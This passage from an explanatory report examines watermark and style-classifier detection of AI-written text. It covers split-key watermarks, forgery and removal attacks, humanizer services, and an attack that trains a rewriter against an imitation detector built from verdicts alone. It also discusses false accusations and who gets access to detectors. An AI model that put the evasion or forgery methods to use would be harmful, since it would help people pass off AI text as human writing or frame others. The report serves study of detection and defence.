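| After replacing 40%, without using verdicts | 92% | 75% | 0.055 |

Attackers who stop at the first negative verdict think the mark is gone, but the provider still finds it in about nine out of ten texts because the full test is more sensitive. Attackers can overcome this by editing more. For the same amount of damage to the text, they did slightly better with verdicts than without them.

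### Using the design in existing watermarks

The same split works for SynthID-Text, the tournament watermark behind Claude's and Gemini's marks. Each key gets its own tournament pattern, and a coin flip decides which pattern applies to each word. Milis and colleagues added this split to their own implementation of SynthID-Text, with 30 tournament rounds per word. Guided rephrasing evaded the provider's detection less often than blind rephrasing, while guided word replacement did better than blind replacement only when the attacker changed few words. This matches the main results for TextSeal, but nobody has tested the split on Anthropic's or Google's systems. A provider could also use the split only for new text, because it can't divide a mark already made with one key.

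No provider appears to have adopted the design. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues wrote that text watermark detectors had not been released. They list Meta's TextSeal among the watermarks already in production. Because TextSeal has two keys, Meta may need to change the least, but it would still have to publish a detector for one of them.

Milis and colleagues argue that publishing a detector is worthwhile even though anyone can remove the mark by rephrasing the text, because much AI text reaches its readers unaltered. Someone who receives an email could check whether an AI agent wrote it, and other companies could build the detector into their own checking tools.

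### Other designs with more than one key or detector

Giving the public a different key from the one that made the mark isn't enough to prevent removal. Miller points out in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?* that someone who can study a detector can often find the nearest version of an item that the detector doesn't flag, without knowing how the owner added the mark. The public half of a split key is open to the same attack, so the provider needs the private half as well.

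A provider could also publish a surrogate, a separate and weaker detector, and keep the real one private. But changes that fool the surrogate may fool the real detector too. Imadache, Giboulot and Furon studied such detectors in *Evaluating the security of public surrogate watermark detectors* (2025). Milis and colleagues use their method, which records the least damage to each text that changes the detector's result. By this measure, guided word replacement evaded detection with the public half of the split key on nearly every text with little damage, but it got past the provider's two tests on only about 40% of texts, however much the text was edited.

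*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) uses several keys to stop forgers who learn a pattern from marked text. The provider picks one key at random for each response, rather than for each word, and accepts a text as genuine only if it detects exactly one key. A forger who learns from many responses learns a mixture of the keys, so the provider often detects several in the forgery. With four keys, the success rate of harmful forgeries fell from 64–87% to 15–26%. For forgeries produced by a model trained to imitate the marked text, it fell to 1–6%.

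If a forgery triggers each of r keys independently with probability p, the chance that it triggers exactly one is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r − 1)

With four keys, a forger's success rate can't exceed 42%, no matter how many marked texts the forger has collected. But this limit applies only if the forger can't sort those texts by key. Attackers who had some labelled examples for each key trained a classifier to sort the rest, and their forgeries succeeded up to 65% of the time.

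Aremu and colleagues assume the detector is private. With a public one, a forger could keep submitting new versions until one was accepted. If the detector also reported the key, it would give forgers the labels they need for sorting. Honest users can also trigger several keys by combining parts of different responses, so Aremu and colleagues recommend reporting such texts as needing review instead of calling them forgeries.

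Neither design is good at catching someone who changes one fact in a genuine marked text, as in the altered biography of Alan Turing. A few such edits leave both halves of a split key almost equally strong. Feng, Zhang and colleagues address this in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) by putting both a robust mark and a fragile one in every word. The robust mark depends on only one preceding token, so it soon recovers after an edit. The fragile mark depends on all the preceding text, so changing one word disrupts it from there to the end.

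The detector reports the text as intact if it finds both marks, and as tampered with if it finds only the robust one. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught between 89.5% and 100% of texts in which attackers had replaced some words or reversed the sentiment, while the best watermark with a single mark caught 23%. The two-mark detector cannot reliably detect a change in the last few words, because such a change disturbs too little of the fragile mark. It also cannot distinguish an honest correction near the beginning from a malicious one.

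Milis and colleagues tried a similar combination, with the public half of their mark more fragile than the private half. On texts of about 300 tokens, this raised the success rate of blind rephrasing from 75% to 90%, because rephrasing destroyed the fragile half and left less of the mark for the full test to detect. The imbalance did reveal rephrasing in very large samples, with the tampering test raising an alarm 99% of the time on about 16,000 tokens of rephrased text.

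### When the public and private verdicts conflict

With a split key, the public can't check the provider's verdict, which will often differ from the public detector's even if nobody attacks the mark. In the experiments, at least 7% of unedited marked texts were missed by the public detector but caught by the full test. This share rose to at least 25% when a tenth of the words were randomly replaced, and to at least 35% when a fifth were.

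Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to social media platforms, regulators, investigators and plagiarism services. A split key would still involve vetting its users. A student could check an essay with the public detector, get a negative result and then fail the school's licensed check, which the student could not repeat.

The provider also has an interest in some of these verdicts. Suppose someone publishes dangerous instructions and the public detector finds the provider's mark in them. The provider can say its private test shows that the mark was forged. That may be true, but the provider would benefit from saying so even if it were false, and the public would have to take its word.

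An alarm for removal could also mislead people about who wrote a text. An 800-word article by a human might have about 200 chance matches under each key. Someone with the public key could replace 60 of the publicly matching words with others that don't match, which would lower T to about −60. Luck would produce such an imbalance in only about one in 6,000 texts, so the provider would report that someone had removed a mark, although the article never had one. The provider should instead describe the alarm as evidence that somebody used the public detector to guide edits.

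An independent examiner could hold a copy of the private key and run both tests on disputed texts. In the EU, a national authority might take this role, since it can already inspect a provider's detector. The provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, as in *PVMark*. *Security analysis of public key watermarking schemes* (Craver and Katzenbeisser, 2001) describes an older, similar scheme in which the public looks for the mark in a scrambled copy of the document. Each round detects the mark with a probability of one half, and the checker can repeat the procedure until they are as certain as they want to be.

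For a split key, the provider would have to prove both the full score and T. It would also have to commit to the private key before the disputed text appeared. Otherwise, it could search for a key that gave the result it wanted.

Settling disputes would give attackers some of the information that the split key is supposed to hide. They could submit their own altered texts as disputes to learn whether the full test still detects the mark. An examiner could limit this by accepting cases only from people who face a specific accusation or penalty, and by refusing to test several versions of the same text.

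## Detectors that look for AI style instead of a mark

A style classifier has no key for a company to keep secret, split or publish, and companies differ on who may use one. Anybody can check an essay with GPTZero or Pangram, while Turnitin sells its detector to institutions and doesn't show students the results.

### How a classifier learns

To build a classifier, a company trains a language model on many texts labelled by origin, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores fit the labels. Pangram has published a training set of 60,000 texts, some written by people, some generated by AI and some written by people and then edited by AI. Detectors trained on it score a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI).

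The training doesn't specify which habits to look for, but some are familiar. Anthropic mentions that AI models often use the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Early detectors instead measured how easily a language model could predict each word. Pangram points out that this method often flags structured human writing, which can be just as predictable.

A classifier's weights are the closest thing it has to a secret key, but they are much easier to approximate than a watermark's random key because they reflect patterns in texts that anyone can collect. Someone who trains their own classifier on similar texts may get a usable imitation without querying the original.

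### An attack that needs only verdicts

In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite AI text so that a detector would classify it as human, while staying close to the original wording and meaning. They tested it on four collections of text. In some experiments, the attacker knew everything about the detector. In others, the attacker could only submit texts and see the verdicts, so the attacker trained an imitation detector on those verdicts and then trained the rewriting model against it.

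With 2,000 verdicts, the attack was about 90% as effective as with full knowledge of the detector. The researchers also attacked two commercial services, Sapling and Scribbr. At most 3% of the AI texts passed as human before the attack. An average of 62% passed after it, ranging from 45% to 79% depending on the service and the type of text. Sapling's 2,000 checks for each type of text cost about $10. Scribbr has since moved to stronger detectors. The researchers didn't test Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram.

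For text watermarks, hiding the scores and giving only a verdict removed most of what an attacker could learn. Hiding the scores protects a classifier much less, because verdicts on many different texts are enough to train an imitation of it. Watching for near-identical uploads wouldn't help, since an attacker submitting 2,000 different texts looks like a school checking a term's essays.

A cap on checks would slow the attack, but the attacker only has to build the rewriting model once. The finished model works without the detector, and its maker can share it. At 150 words each, 2,000 texts come to 300,000 words. GPTZero's free tier allows 10,000 words a month, according to Sacra's *GPTZero freemium teacher adoption funnel*, so checking them all with one free account would take two and a half years. A paid plan, which Sacra lists at $15 to $45, covers that many words in a month.

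Meng and colleagues propose a defence in which a language model rewrites every text before the detector sees it, both in training and in use. This removes many of the small changes that an attacker relies on. It cut evasion to below 20% on news articles and below 10% on the other three collections, with one exception, where their own attack did better. But rewriting also removes some of the differences between human and AI writing, so a school that used this defence would wrongly accuse more students. The false positive rate rose from 15% to 64% on news articles, and from 0.6–3.4% to 1.8–10.4% on the other collections.

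### Humanizers

Most people who want to evade a classifier don't need to train anything, because companies sell rewriting services called humanizers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts, AI versions of them, and the same AI versions after one such service had rewritten them. The table shows the share each detector flagged.

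| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Original, reworded by AI | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| New abstract, written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 2% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

An author who had AI improve their own abstract was therefore far more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write a whole abstract and then ran it through a humanizer. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because the rewording prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose, not just corrected grammar. Pangram reports that its published detectors give near-human scores to texts in which the writing tool Grammarly only fixed mistakes.

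*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested 11 commercial humanizers with seven commercial detectors. The average probability that the detectors gave to a human author ranged from 13% for the least effective humanizer to 96% for the most effective. Each service also changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of these changes were harmless rewordings of sample phrases, but 10 of the 11 services altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents, so a student who doesn't proofread the result may hand in false figures.

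The student doesn't need access to the detector for any of this. If the humanizer that Karr and colleagues tested leaves at most 4% of texts flagged, checking the result first can help with only those texts. The humanizer's makers may have used detectors' answers to develop it, but other research suggests they could have done so without them. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram mostly classify text from base models, which are language models not yet trained to be assistants, as human. When one base model continued human-written sentences, the two detectors rated its text 97% and 99% likely to be human on average, compared with 30% and 17% for text from the assistant version. The researchers used this finding to build an effective rewriting method without any detector's answers.

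*Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) measured how much a detector's answers help when training a model to rewrite text. At one setting, the model trained with the answers evaded detection 94.6% of the time, and a version trained without them did so 92.4% of the time. The answers mainly improved quality, as the version trained without them wrote less natural text and kept slightly less of the meaning. Just asking for a rewrite in a particular author's style can also help text evade detection. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (2026), this lowered a commercial detector's average score from 68% to 11%.

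### Who can run a check

Turnitin's restriction therefore does little to stop people from evading detection and mainly affects students who want to check their own work. Turnitin's *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?* explains that only institutions with a particular licence get AI detection and that students can't see the reports, though an instructor may download and share one. UW-Superior's guidance, *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, describes the same arrangement.

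| Detector | Who can run it | What an accused student can do |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Licensed institutions | Read the report if the instructor shares it |
| GPTZero | Anyone, with a free monthly allowance | Check the essay and earlier drafts |
| Pangram | Individuals and institutions | Check the essay and earlier drafts |
| Pangram's two downloadable models | Anyone, for non-commercial use | Check drafts privately, with less accurate software |

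ORISE's *GPTZero*, a company profile on the site of a US science-education institute, describes GPTZero's free tier as designed for all students and teachers. Pangram goes further by publishing two small detectors that run on a laptop, though users must share their contact details to download the larger one, Pangram's *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*. Pangram says nobody should use either model to enforce rules on AI use. It keeps its more accurate commercial model on its own servers, much like a provider that publishes a weaker surrogate for its watermark detector. Text that evades the small models may also evade the commercial one, but Pangram doesn't say how often in its announcement.

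Open access to a detector helps honest and dishonest users in almost the same way. In *Pangram is good*, Wheeler (2026) says he used Pangram to check whether his AI-assisted writing was "too obviously AI". Someone planning to pass off AI work as their own would run the same check, and Pangram couldn't distinguish the two users from their text alone.

A student whose school uses Turnitin can try GPTZero instead, but the results may differ. Karr and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPTZero and Pangram on the recent abstracts and their AI versions. Agreement between the two detectors was 0.54, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A clean result from one detector is therefore weak evidence of what another will report, and a student can't use it to show that Turnitin was wrong.

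A dispute can change when the accused person can run the same detector. The Daily Dot's *Student Accused Of Using AI Turns The Tables On Professor's Own Paper* (2026) retells a Reddit post by a graduate student, who wrote that a detector had flagged both their thesis chapter and a paper by the professor who had accused them. Nobody has verified the story, and two positive results don't prove that either is wrong. But a professor who knows they wrote their own paper without AI would have good reason to doubt the detector.

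Writers outside universities face similar accusations when editors use detectors to screen submissions. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that writers who say they were falsely accused don't know what triggered the result. Access to the detector only partly solves this. A writer can delete one paragraph at a time and see when the verdict changes, but the classifier gives no reason the writer could dispute, such as a count of matching words.

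Such experiments can also mislead. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes tests in which Pangram 4.1 classified identical sentences differently when the surrounding text changed. A student who tests only the disputed paragraph may therefore get a different answer from a school that tested the whole essay. To repeat the school's check, the student needs the same file and detector version.

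### How often classifiers accuse the wrong person

The best commercial classifiers now make few mistakes on ordinary human writing. *America Has a Pangram Problem* cites a University of Chicago paper that found almost no false positives from Pangram on about 3,000 texts of roughly 500 to 1,000 words. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle tested his students' reading responses, and Pangram rated all 278 from before ChatGPT's launch as human. By the 3/n rule, this puts the false positive rate for such writing below about 1.1%. The 306 older abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues give a similar limit for each of their two detectors.

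These limits still allow many false accusations. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a university system that checked a million honest essays would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. Old texts may also be an easy test, because a company can collect large amounts of writing from before 2022 and train its detector to recognise it as human.

Recent writing is harder to judge because nobody knows how much of it involved AI. Among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or academic prose with many long words may look more like AI writing. Karr and colleagues found higher scores for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, but they analysed human and AI versions together, so this doesn't show that the vocabulary causes false alarms.

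Detectors differ widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI. Pangram reports that its commercial model flagged none of 91 human texts, while its two downloadable models flagged 5% and 10% of them, and two older methods that rely on predictability flagged 56% and 67%. Wang and colleagues asked a general-purpose AI model whether a person or an AI had written each text. It identified humanized text better than four specialised detectors did, but also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks the same question may get a similarly unreliable answer.

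Recent independent figures for non-native writers are scarce. Pangram says that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native English writing. Karr and colleagues did not study multilingual writers as a group, but their results suggest another risk for these writers, who have more reason to ask AI to improve their English. A school that permits such help but treats any positive result as cheating can punish them unfairly even when the detector is correct.

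Users can also misunderstand a result. deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complains that many people read Pangram's "100% AI" as 100% confidence, when it means that the software attributes the whole text to AI. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report* warns that a score isn't meant to give a definitive answer on its own. In its sister product iThenticate, Turnitin replaces scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk to avoid false positives, according to its guide. Turnitin gives this coarser answer to protect honest writers rather than a watermark key.

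### How the differences affect access

Opening a classifier is less risky than opening a watermark detector, because the company can partly undo the damage from an attack. It can retrain the classifier and use the new version on older texts too, whereas a watermark provider must keep testing for the old key as long as texts that carry it are in circulation. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* cites an older study in which Pangram's detection of humanized text rose from 73% to 94% with a version built to catch it.

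Retraining a detector may not fix it for long, as the later results from Karr and colleagues suggest. In one experiment by Meng and colleagues, retraining a detector on 200 texts from one rewriting model cut evasion to 11%, but a newly trained rewriting model raised it to 71%. Even without attacks, companies have to keep retraining their detectors as new language models come out. Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026 after earlier versions had mistaken text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models for human writing. Since an update can change the verdict on an old essay, a school should record which version it used, and an accused student should be able to run that version.

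The risk of false accusations is a stronger reason for openness. A watermark can also produce false alarms, but its designers can calculate roughly how often, whatever the writer's style. A classifier's error rate can't be calculated that way and may differ between chemists and theologians, so outsiders have to measure it on many kinds of writing. Reagle tested 578 student responses for around $30, without having to persuade the company that he qualified as an expert. At about five cents each, 3,000 checks would cost about $160.

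Open classifiers also let strangers accuse people in public, and that risk was one of the better arguments for vetting the users of text watermark detectors. But those strangers can already use GPTZero and Pangram. If Turnitin keeps its detector closed, it prevents few public accusations, and students whose school accuses them can't repeat the test the school used.

Forgery, the main danger of publishing a watermark's scores, has no close equivalent here. A classifier's verdict doesn't show which company's model wrote the text, so nobody can use it to attribute a harmful statement to a particular company. Somebody could still frame a journalist by having a chatbot reword an article and presenting the result as the journalist's original draft. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that AI had reworded, so this trick would often work without any access to the detector.

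A company that runs a style detector therefore risks less than a watermark provider would by showing an accused writer the score for each passage. The scores might help some people disguise AI text, but Meng and colleagues almost always managed to do so with verdicts alone. A modest first step for Turnitin would be to show students their reports by default once a school accuses them, and to let them submit earlier drafts to the same detector.
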